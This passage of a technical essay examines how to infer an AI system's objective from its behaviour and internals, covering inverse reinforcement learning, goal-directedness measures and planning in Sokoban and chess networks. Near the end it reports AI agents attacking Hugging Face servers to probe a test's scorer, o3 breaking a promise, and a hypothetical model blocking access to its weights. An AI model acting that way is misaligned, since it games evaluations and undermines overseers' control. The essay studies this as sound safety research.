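Orseau and colleagues found a related difficulty. If devices can be any program, one of them simulates agents, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a constant number of extra bits. They suggest weakening this effect by penalising devices for running time, but their method doesn't penalise agents for planning time, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the number of bits counted for an agent's utility function, which on the grid would raise the goal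 from 6.6 bits to 13.3. This might give sensible answers, but the factor of two is a choice, and a different factor would move the boundary between agents and devices.

Testing a proposed AI design this way has a more practical problem. A commenter on *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* pointed out that we would have to work out how the system behaves and compare it with a maximiser. If we can do that, we can probably check directly whether it would deceive us.

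### Whether training favours simple objectives

So far, simplicity has been a rule for choosing between descriptions. The rule would be better justified if training itself tended to produce simple systems, as many researchers believe it does.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a result that connects the two. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters slightly at each training step. Musat studies looped transformers, networks that apply the same block of computation repeatedly and can therefore run any program. Their parameters are multiples of a smallest size δ. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the smallest total parameter size that can compute it, measured in units of δ, is approximately

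K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The approximation becomes exact as K(f) grows. If the shortest program for f has a million bits, the formula gives the equivalent of about 50,000 parameters of the smallest size. So among networks that fit the training data equally well, the one with the smallest parameters computes something close to the simplest function.

But the theorem is about the best possible network, which training may not find. Musat also considered very large networks with independently random parameters. Either almost none of them had small total parameter size, or almost all never produced any output. This is evidence against the idea that most networks with small parameters compute simple functions.

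According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers have described the bias towards simple functions precisely only in very specific settings. Whether networks minimise Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size, parameter size or something else is still an open question. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory had a proof connecting the simplicity of a *class* of models to success on new data, while the recent explanations concern the simplicity of individual models and lack such a proof. Musat does derive a guarantee for individual looped networks, but it assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover an agent trained on red doors that now meets blue ones.

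Even a perfect bias towards simple functions would determine only the policy, not how to divide it into a planner and an objective. The grid agent's goal, its reversed goal and its trivial utility function all describe the same policy, so the smallest network that computes it is the same for all three. The bias could still make goal-seeking more likely if a planner with a simple goal is the shortest program that does well in training. We would then have reason to expect a policy like the grid agent's instead of one with no pattern.

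The goals that are simple for a network may also differ from those that are simple for us. "Go to the red object" and "go to the square object" are about equally long in English, but the maze agents that Brown and Young trained tended to follow shape more than colour. To work out which of two equally short goals an agent has learned, we would have to know which features its network learns easily, or watch what the agent does when the goals conflict.

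## Inferring an objective from behaviour and testing its predictions

When an agent has to choose between two goals, its choice is evidence about which one it has, even if both goals are equally simple. To use this evidence, we observe the system, infer its behavioural objective, predict what it will do in a situation we did not use for the inference, and compare the result with what a rival hypothesis predicts.

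Suppose we have only seen a system at the left junction of the environment with two junctions, where it always chooses ending A. We might infer that it ranks A above the other endings, which predicts that it will also choose A at the right junction. But the road to A is also the leftmost road at the left junction, so the system may instead always take the leftmost road. If the leftmost road at the right junction leads to C, this second hypothesis predicts that the system will choose C there. Observing one choice at the right junction will therefore refute at least one of the two hypotheses, and a choice of B would refute both.

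The trivial utility function also fits everything the system has done at the left junction, but we can't write down its values at the right junction until we know what the system does there. Three trivial functions fit the record so far, one for each ending the system might choose next. Weighted equally, they assign each ending a probability of 1/3, whereas the hypothesis that the system ranks A highest assigns A a probability of 1. If the system then chooses A, the odds in favour of this hypothesis are multiplied by 3. After ten new junctions with the same result, the odds have grown by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

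A single choice of B would have refuted the ranking, assuming the system makes no mistakes. We could then have added an exception, such as "A is best, except at the sixth junction". The revised objective would fit perfectly, but only because we had already seen the answer, so it would need a new test. If we kept adding exceptions, we would end up with the trivial utility function for the junctions we have seen.

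### What one environment leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms infer an objective from behaviour. They have to assume some rule that connects the two, and the simplest is that the agent is optimal. Each choice then implies that the chosen action has a return at least as high as any available alternative.

For example, suppose an agent in the four-ending environment continues to A. In the limit as γ approaches 1, this shows that no ending has a higher reward than A. If the rewards all differ, 6 of the 24 possible orders remain, and watching the agent again in the same environment will not reduce that number. O comes second in two of the six. If someone closes the road to A, the agent will switch off under those two orders and continue under the other four. So even if an agent has declined to switch off every time we watched it, we may not know what it will do when its favourite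 ending is unavailable.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes picking the reward function that separates the observed policy most clearly from worse ones. This gives a single reward function, but it depends on the selection rule as well as on the agent's behaviour.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If we double all the rewards on states, or add 5 to each of them, an agent in a process that never ends will behave the same way in every environment. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this "representational" unidentifiability, and compares it to stating a reward in cents instead of dollars. It calls ambiguity about the order of O, B and C "experimental", because the agent's behaviour in another environment would reveal the order.

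Other changes to the reward are harder to notice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable under several assumptions about the agent, even with unlimited data. One important kind of change is potential shaping. We assign any number Φ to each state, then add

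γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for every step.

Suppose an agent in the four-ending environment has γ = 0.9 and gets 1 per step in O and nothing elsewhere. It switches off, for a return of 9. If Φ is 10 at the junction and 0 everywhere else, shaping adds a bonus of 9 for stepping into the junction and a penalty of 10 for stepping out. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9 and cancels the bonus exactly, and the agent still switches off. Rearranging the environment would not distinguish the two reward functions either, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount rate.

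The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. In the two-junction environment, an agent that continues goes left or right with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for going left and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for going right leaves the average unchanged, so continuing is as attractive as before.

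### Why mistakes are informative

An optimal agent shows which actions are best but not how the others compare. An agent that makes mistakes can tell us more. Many algorithms assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions.

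Suppose that A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 at the junction, and β is 1. The agent chooses them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. We can recover the gaps between the three values from these frequencies. An optimal agent would always choose A, so we couldn't tell from its choices whether it preferred B to C.

Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and S′-redistribution are the only ambiguities left by a full Boltzmann-rational policy. The same holds for an agent that maximises reward plus entropy. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the inferred reward therefore ranks all policies correctly in the environment where we observed the agent. A reward inferred from an optimal policy identifies only the best policies, except in the smallest possible environments. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement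 Learning* (2026) extends the same basic limit to much more general sets of states and actions for agents that maximise reward plus entropy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why the limit holds. If two rewards produce the same behaviour, no method that uses only data on that behaviour can tell them apart.

But these results assume that we have the right rule for how the agent makes mistakes. Skalse and Abate find that if an algorithm assumes the agent is optimal and the agent follows any other rule, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies. The Boltzmann assumption is safer, because it still leads to the right optimal policies as long as the agent gives every action some probability and gives the optimal actions the highest probability. However, the inferred reward is guaranteed to rank *all* policies correctly only if the agent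 follows the Boltzmann rule, though the assumed value of β may be wrong.

A habitual mistake violates even the weaker condition. The grid agent always went left in three of the cells below its goal, so its most probable move there was a bad one. An algorithm built to allow for occasional slips would infer that the agent had a reason to go left.

The substitution argument's second premise is that the system's policy is optimal for its learned objective. If we find a utility function u by assuming that the policy is optimal for it, its fit is no evidence for that premise. We need either a successful prediction or some independent reason to believe the premise.

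### Moving to a new environment

A reward that predicts behaviour perfectly in one environment can fail in a nearly identical one. In the two-junction example, suppose the chance of going left rises from 50% to 51%. The added rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 now average 20 instead of 0. Suppose also that switching off is worth 9 and the endings beyond the junctions are worth nothing. An agent with the added rewards should then continue, while one without them should still switch off.

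Changing the discount rate has a similar effect on potential shaping. With γ = 0.5, the penalty for leaving the junction counts for only 5, so continuing earns the bonus of 9 for a net gain of 4, compared with 1 for switching off. The shaped reward therefore predicts that the agent will continue, whereas with γ = 0.9 it predicted that the agent would switch off.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the new environment differs from the old one even slightly in a single state, some rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well are as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows. The same is true of any change in the discount rate, provided the agent's actions affect what happens.

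These are worst cases. Few people would attribute a reward of 1,000 for being sent left to an agent that shows no interest in going left, and a preference for simple rewards would exclude that reward. Skalse and colleagues also note that their strong result about transfer requires allowing the reward to depend on the state the agent lands in. So an inferred objective may well carry over to a new environment, but we need a reason other than its fit to the old one to be confident that it will.

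If two rewards imply different behaviour in a new environment, we can put the agent there and see which one matches what it does. Cao and colleagues show that, for agents that maximise reward plus entropy, observing behaviour under two discount rates or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about their reward. Researchers can easily change an environment such as a maze, but there is no obvious way to make a trained network discount the future differently.

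### Choosing the experiments

Amin and Singh ask how much we could learn by choosing the environments ourselves. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that it passes on the way. Changing the walls can show that the agent also values y. In one maze, it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the agent stays where it ends up and the discount factor γ is 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

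If we can build any environment we like, the procedure takes only 27 experiments for 1,000 states. First we pair up the states, and in each pair we let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. We can test all the pairs in one experiment, so a knockout tournament finds the best state in 10 experiments, and another 10 find the worst. Then, for each remaining state, we let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the state it is in is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty for every state at once, so 7 more are enough to find all the values to within 0.01.

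With only one environment, the results can be much worse. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10×10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They tried a standard method for inferring rewards with many combinations of maze and settings. Even the best combination misestimated the reward on at least one square by more than 5.

However, the number of environments matters less than what the agent can do in them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studies rewards that depend on features of the environment, and proves that the remaining ambiguity depends on how those features can differ between the agent's possible routes. In the red-door mazes, every door is red and nothing else is. A reward of 1 for doors, 1 for red things, or 0.5 for each gives every route the same score, so more mazes of this kind would not help.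 A single maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door would help, because the three rewards would give different scores to a route that reaches only one of them.

Amin and Singh's procedure assumes that the agent has the same reward function in every environment and is optimal in all of them. We cannot take either assumption for granted with a trained network. A maze with teleporting squares may be so unlike anything in training that the network behaves erratically, and we could then infer little from its choices about what it pursues in ordinary mazes. The network may also pursue different things in different kinds of maze. We can detect this if the inferred reward stops predicting the network's choices, but we then have to report an objective for each range of situations instead of a single u.

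### What moving the coin tested

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind in CoinRun by moving the coin. Until then, "get the coin" and "reach the end" had predicted the same behaviour. The agent still ran to the end, which is strong evidence that the coin was not its objective, because an agent that can get past every obstacle in the level can also pick up a coin along the way.

It is weaker evidence that the agent's objective is to reach the end, since "keep moving right" predicts the same behaviour. We would need a level that ends on the left to separate these two hypotheses. As with the red-door agent, a well-tuned routine with no objective could take the same route.

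The effect of moving the coin in 2% of the training levels fits the result about features, because agents that pursued the coin and agents that ran to the end scored differently on those levels. This small change was enough to produce a different behavioural objective, so we should be careful about assuming that two systems with similar training have the same one.

The experiment was early and used a small network in a simple game. Later work has done more than show that an agent's objective can differ from the training reward. For instance, the scores that Brown and Young gave to objects also predicted choices between pairs they had held back. That is better evidence of a stable preference than a single surprising choice, because the scores could easily have failed to predict the choices between new pairs.

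### A measure of goal-directedness

Besides comparing particular objectives, we might also ask how well *any* objective predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming it is optimising that function.

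Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes left or right. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

To turn the utility function into a prediction, MacDermott and colleagues use a soft-optimal policy. For a single decision, this is the policy

π(a|s) = e^(βU(s,a)) / (sum of e^(βU(s,a′)) over all actions a′),

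where U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s. If β is 0, the policy is random, and as β grows, it approaches the optimal policy. For any given level of expected utility, a soft-optimal policy is the most random policy that reaches it, so it assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond how well it does. For a sequence of decisions, U also has to include what the agent can expect from later steps.

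Now suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. We calculate the score as follows:

1. We choose the β that predicts the mouse best. Here it is about 1.10, which makes the soft-optimal policy go towards the cheese 90% of the time as well.
2. We take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to what the mouse does: 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33.
3. We subtract the same average for random guessing, which is ln ½ ≈ −0.69.

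The result is about 0.37 nats, a nat being the unit of information for natural logarithms. These are the scores for other mice:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

We can read the score as the strength of the evidence from an average choice. If a mouse makes 20 choices and goes towards the cheese in 18 of them, the soft-optimal policy makes this record about 1,600 times as likely as random choice does. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels it. A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, since a soft-optimal policy with a negative β predicts its choices just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who finds this odd can give such a mouse a negative score instead.

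### Choosing what the utility may depend on

If we don't know what the mouse wants, we can calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. The result depends heavily on the class. These are the scores for the four deterministic mice and a random one, if utility may depend on three different things:

| What the mouse does | Getting the cheese | Which end it reaches | The cheese's position and the mouse's own move |
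|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two columns, a high score is informative because half of the deterministic mice don't get it. In the last column they all do, because the class now includes the trivial utility function of every policy, and a deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for its own. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniquely optimal policy always gets the maximum score, so every deterministic policy gets it when the class is unrestricted. The measure can still distinguish a deterministic mouse from a random one, but no longer a mouse that wants cheese from one that always turns left.

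They acknowledge this and say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. Any such measure has to exclude trivial utility functions, and theirs does so by letting the user specify that utility can't depend on the system's actions. But if the user excludes what the system actually pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

Even with a sensible class of utility functions, the one with the highest score may not be what we would call the system's goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small gridworld with a cliff, and made the task easier by adding more goal squares. As they did, the policies scored lower on the true reward function, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But the highest score across all the utility functions they considered stayed high. The policies always went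 to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true one. If someone had removed the nearest squares, this narrower function would have given the agent no reason to go to the others.

The measure has the same difficulty telling means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a final result only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the final one. Suppose an agent can open chests only by collecting keys. Its score for keys will be at least as high as its score for chests, whichever is its goal. To find out which it is, we would have to give the agent another way to open the chests, or keys that don't open anything.

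### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples are variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so all routes are equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, and we cannot tell whether it is searching or wandering. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes. We again cannot tell from its behaviour whether it wanted to get there.

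MacDermott and colleagues have a fairly good reply to both cases. Their measure gives a score of 0 when the system's choices cannot affect its utility, and they accept that a system can have a goal even when the score provides no evidence of one. If there is no cheese in the corridor, we should put some there and look again. If the mouse is trapped by a black hole, we could test it somewhere it can escape.

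Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate part of this reply, pointing out that whether the mouse's choices affect its utility depends on how we describe the outcomes. If "reaching the black hole from the left" and "reaching it from the right" are different outcomes, the mouse does have a choice, and a mouse that always goes left looks highly goal-directed. The user of the measure again has to choose between coarse and fine descriptions.

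Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, it might want to eat it now or save it for later, and it might accept the protein alone. Each added condition defines a different goal, and we can add conditions indefinitely, so no finite series of tests will single out one goal from all the others that predict the same results so far.

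For many purposes, we don't need to identify a single objective. If we only want to know whether the mouse will go left, we can ignore any difference between goals that all predict it will. But to apply a theorem about optimal agents, we need a particular u, or at least a class that u belongs to. Two goals that give the same predictions in every maze we have tried may give different predictions about switching off, so we would have to test for that difference, even if we can ignore the difference between cheddar and mozzarella.

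Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They are right that the result depends on which hypotheses someone includes. But two people who agree on the hypotheses and the test will get the same odds, whatever they believed beforehand. Rajcic and Søgaard's position therefore allows quite objective claims of the form "this hypothesis predicted the system's choices better than that one".

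Rajcic and Søgaard have a similar worry about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to predict a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this result as a sign that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. But the networks were very small, and the classifiers used raw weights instead of what the networks computed while running. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used.

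Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems in realistic simulations instead of measuring their goals. They compare this to pilots learning in a simulator, where mistakes don't kill anyone. We would still have to decide whether a system's behaviour in the simulation predicts its behaviour elsewhere. They acknowledge this difficulty, and add that people may use AI systems in ways that today's simulations don't cover.

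### Language models that can't and language models that won't

Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a language model whose objective might be to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. If the model doesn't block anyone in a test, it may not have that objective, or it may have it but lack the ability to achieve it. This ambiguity didn't arise in CoinRun, because the agent clearly could reach the coin.

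Tom Everitt and others published a method in 2025 for separating a model's goal-directedness from its capability. The experimenter first measures what the model can do in controlled conditions, then predicts how well it would do at a larger task if it made full use of its abilities. Comparing this prediction with the model's actual performance shows how fully it uses those abilities.

For example, suppose a model completes 40% of tasks that have three steps. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time when someone asks for that step alone, the best we could expect is about 0.8³ = 51%, so it is using most of its ability. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, we should expect about 86%, and a result of 40% suggests that it isn't really pursuing the task. (Its errors may also interact, or it may lose track of the plan, so we would want to measure those abilities too.)

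The method relies on the model showing its full ability in the first stage. It also compares the model with the best it could do given its limitations, which is a lower standard than the optimality in the theorems. A model could use all its abilities to pursue u and still be far from optimal for u.

Another approach is to ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a utility to each outcome so that the model usually prefers the one with higher utility. With enough outcomes, this is a demanding test. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and if the model answered each at random, the chance that its answers were consistent with any ranking would be only about one in 10 million.

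But consistent answers may have a trivial explanation. Suppose the model always picks the first option, and the experimenter always lists the outcomes in alphabetical order. The answers then fit a perfect ranking, in which the model prefers outcomes that come earlier in the alphabet. If the experimenter swaps the options, every preference reverses. Rewording the outcomes is a similar test. A utility function that still fits the answers after both changes is a better description of how the model answers questions, but we would still have to check whether it predicts what the model does when it can act. For example, a model that says it prefers to save its user's money might agree to every upgrade when it is buying a gym membership.

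The experiment by Højmark and colleagues on OpenAI's o3 involved an action, and the two rival hypotheses, that o3 was following the grader and that it was following the leadership, predicted opposite results. Their conclusion about why the model broke its promise was therefore more than a plausible story.

METR's explanation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test's scorer worked. Its predictions have not been tested, because it explains something that had already happened. Other motives could have led the agents to the same servers. They might have been looking for the answers to the test, or some might have joined in only because other agents had started.

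We could separate these explanations by running similar agents in a sealed copy of the environment and changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the test | Wants to understand the scorer | Wants the answers | Follows other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents get a full description of the scorer, but no answers | Attacks become rarer | Attacks continue | Attacks continue if others attack |
| Agents get the answers, but no description of the scorer | Attacks continue | Attacks become rarer | Attacks continue if others attack |
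| Each agent works alone | Attacks continue | Attacks continue | Attacks become rarer |

The predictions are only rough. An agent might want to understand the scorer as a means to a high score, and having the answers would remove its reason to attack. An attack might also be too difficult for an agent working alone, so we would have to check whether a single agent can carry one out. Still, the attribution would rule out some behaviour. If agents with a full description of the scorer attacked just as often as before, it would be hard to maintain that they did so to find out how the scorer worked.

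## Looking for an objective represented inside the system

When two hypotheses about a system's objective make the same predictions in every test we can run, we may still be able to tell them apart by examining the computation that produces the behaviour. The strictest proposal is that a system has an objective only if it represents that objective and uses it to choose what to do. By this standard, a bottle cap has no objective, and neither does a chess program that looks up its moves in a table, however well it plays.

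An objective of this kind is called a mesa-objective. When Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, nobody had found a clear example in a trained agent. Researchers have since examined the internals of several networks that play games or solve mazes. For each network, we can ask whether they found an objective, a plan or only a model of the world.

### Options, scores and choices

The definition of a mesa-optimizer combines three claims. The system represents several options, it has a score for each of them, and it selects an option because of its score. Suppose we are examining a trained network at the junction in the four-ending environment, where it usually chooses A. These are some results that would support each claim:

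| Claim | What we can decode | What happens if we change it | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Signs of A, B and C before the network moves | Erasing the signs of A stops it choosing A | The same signs appear in new layouts |
| Scores | A number for each ending, highest for A | Raising B's number above A's makes it choose B | The numbers predict its choice if someone closes the road to A |
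| Selection | The choice matches the highest number | Cutting the link from the numbers to the action makes the choice ignore them | The highest number wins in new layouts too |

To decode information from a network, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a fact from the network's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also edit the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

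Almost any network satisfies the three claims if we read them loosely. A network that outputs action probabilities typically computes a number for each action first, and the action with the highest number gets the highest probability. Calling the actions options and the numbers scores would bring us back to an objective that favours whatever the network does. The score therefore has to belong to the predicted *result* of an option. In the two-junction environment, a network with a single number for ending A would use it at both junctions, so one edit to that number should affect both choices, whereas a network with separate numbers for "A from the left" and "A from the right" would need two edits.

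If we found such scores, the number for O would show whether the network ranks switching off second or last. We can't easily learn this by watching the network if it has always gone to A.

### Competence requires a world model

To score the result of an option, a network has to predict that result. Jonathan Richens and others proved in 2025 that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain the information for such predictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates and extends their theorem.

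The agent in the theorem receives its goal as an instruction, such as "visit this state, then go straight to that one". A goal's depth n is the number of such steps. For every goal of depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem also assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose we add roads from all the endings of the two-junction environment back to the start, and we want to find out how often continuing leads to the left junction. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. If its first action is a, it succeeds if the next 100 attempts at continuing lead left at most k times. If its first action is b, it succeeds if they lead left more than k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely result, so it should choose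 b when k is small and a when k is large. If continuing leads left half the time, it should switch from b to a at about k = 50, and if continuing leads left 70% of the time, at about k = 70. We can therefore estimate the probability p by asking about different values of k. The theorem guarantees that the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.024 for goals of depth 1,001.

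The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the full state. Cifuentes removes both assumptions, but δ must be less than 1/2 if the agent randomises. An agent that tosses a fair coin between a and b wins half the time in any environment, which is at least half the best possible chance, yet we can learn nothing about p from its choices. Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals at which the agent must be competent, from doubly exponential in n to exponential.

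None of this shows what the agent would pursue without an instruction. The theorem applies to an agent that is equally good at "go left more than 50 times" and "go left at most 50 times", and that has the same model of the environment in both cases. The theorem also doesn't show where in the activations to find the model, since the proof extracts it from the agent's responses to questions. It doesn't cover an agent that is good at only one thing, like the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level.

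### Plans in a Sokoban network

Most of the detailed evidence about learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network in these experiments gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 0.1 at every step. It has no built-in planning procedure or model of the rules. Earlier work had shown that it solves more levels when given a few extra computation steps before it moves, which suggested that it was planning.

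Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a probe to predict, for each square, which way a box there would move next. It predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the network's activations to make the probe predict a different direction, the box moved in that direction 49% of the time. In 82.5% of cases, the edit worked for at least one alternative direction without immediately getting the box stuck.

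The other probes show that decoding information from a network is not enough to establish that the network uses it. One probe predicted fairly well which box the network would push next, with an F1 score of 74% (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). But editing the activations along that probe changed the action as intended only 5.5% of the time, so the network apparently made little use of the information the probe decoded.

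Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether they could replace a whole plan in a network of the same design. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They then edited the network's activations to represent a plan that avoids the short route and starts along the long one. In 200 levels the player had to walk to the boxes, and in another 200 it had to push a box. When they edited the last layer, the network took the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the pushing levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of the same size.

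This is strong evidence that the network uses a plan. Bush and colleagues also saw signs that it evaluates plans. In some levels, the decoded plan first followed an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. But they decoded directions of movement, not scores, so their edits replaced one plan with another without showing why the network would have chosen the short route. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had tried and failed to decode a value for each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

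A year later, much the same group came to a different conclusion about the same network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found they could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory contains 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each the shape of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move from that square in a particular direction. Clearing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 cut it by only 10.5%, while clearing a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41.3%.

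Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how the network builds a plan. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase it, which lets another path grow. If two directions compete on the same square, the one with the larger number suppresses the other. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both paths survived.

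The network therefore has options, the partial paths, and numbers that determine which one it follows. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to a value function and conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Their most revealing test used a level with a route of 13 squares and one of 7. They started the network with both routes partly planned, each two squares short of the target, and it took the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it took the short one.

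The longer route earns at least 0.6 less training reward, since it takes six more pushes and each push reduces the reward by 0.1. The network normally takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the numbers do not appear to depend on the number of steps. We would not have guessed this from its usual behaviour, which looks like a dislike of long routes.

This is the best evidence here for all three parts of the definition, but the mechanism is not quite a learned utility function. The numbers measure how strongly a partial path has developed, which is more like a rule for guiding a search than a ranking of finished results. We don't know from these experiments, for example, how the network would rank two boxes on targets against three. "Connect boxes to targets" is only a summary of what the mechanism does, though it is a fair one and has been checked by intervention.

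The two studies also show that failing to decode a score is weak evidence that there isn't one. The same applies to Rajcic and Søgaard's failure to identify a network's task from its raw weights.

### A chess network that finds a move and plays another

Chess-playing networks are much larger and face a harder game. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a separate search program, but Jenner and colleagues used the network alone, which picks a move after processing the position once. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not.

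For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed puzzle into a run on the original. If the network's confidence in the right move fell, that square's activations had carried information important to the choice.

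The square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered a lot. Copying its activations at one middle layer reduced the odds of the right move by a factor of about 6.6 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most important other square, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, reduced the odds by a factor of about 1.7. A probe could also predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

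So the network looks ahead in these positions. But Jenner and colleagues looked for the best line of play, and a representation of one line is a plan, not a comparison of options. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

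A network may find the best line but not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer of the same network into a choice of move. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the network played a different one. When the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they found the same signs of look-ahead.

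The network has a second output that predicts the result of the game. Sandmann and colleagues used it to compare the positions after the right move and after the move the network chose. This output gave the position after the right move a higher chance of winning in 97.0% of the puzzles. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them the network played a quiet move instead.

The researchers think the last layers favour safe play too strongly. To test this, they edited the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because Leela's policy network learns to copy the results of the search program, and on these puzzles that program put 93.1% of its effort, on average, into the right move.

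This is a problem for the claim about selection, because the network can estimate its chance of winning well while something else decides the move. However, the network does not rate both positions when it chooses a move, and Sandmann and colleagues had to give it each one separately. We could say that the rating was never part of the choice, but then we would have no reason to treat it as the policy network's objective.

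Given enough search, the complete engine does better and recovers the right moves, because the search program uses the predicted results to decide which lines to explore. So whether "the system" selects moves by their chance of winning depends on whether we mean the network or the engine. People designed the engine's search, so it provides little evidence about whether training creates a mesa-optimizer.

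### Changing where an agent thinks the goal is

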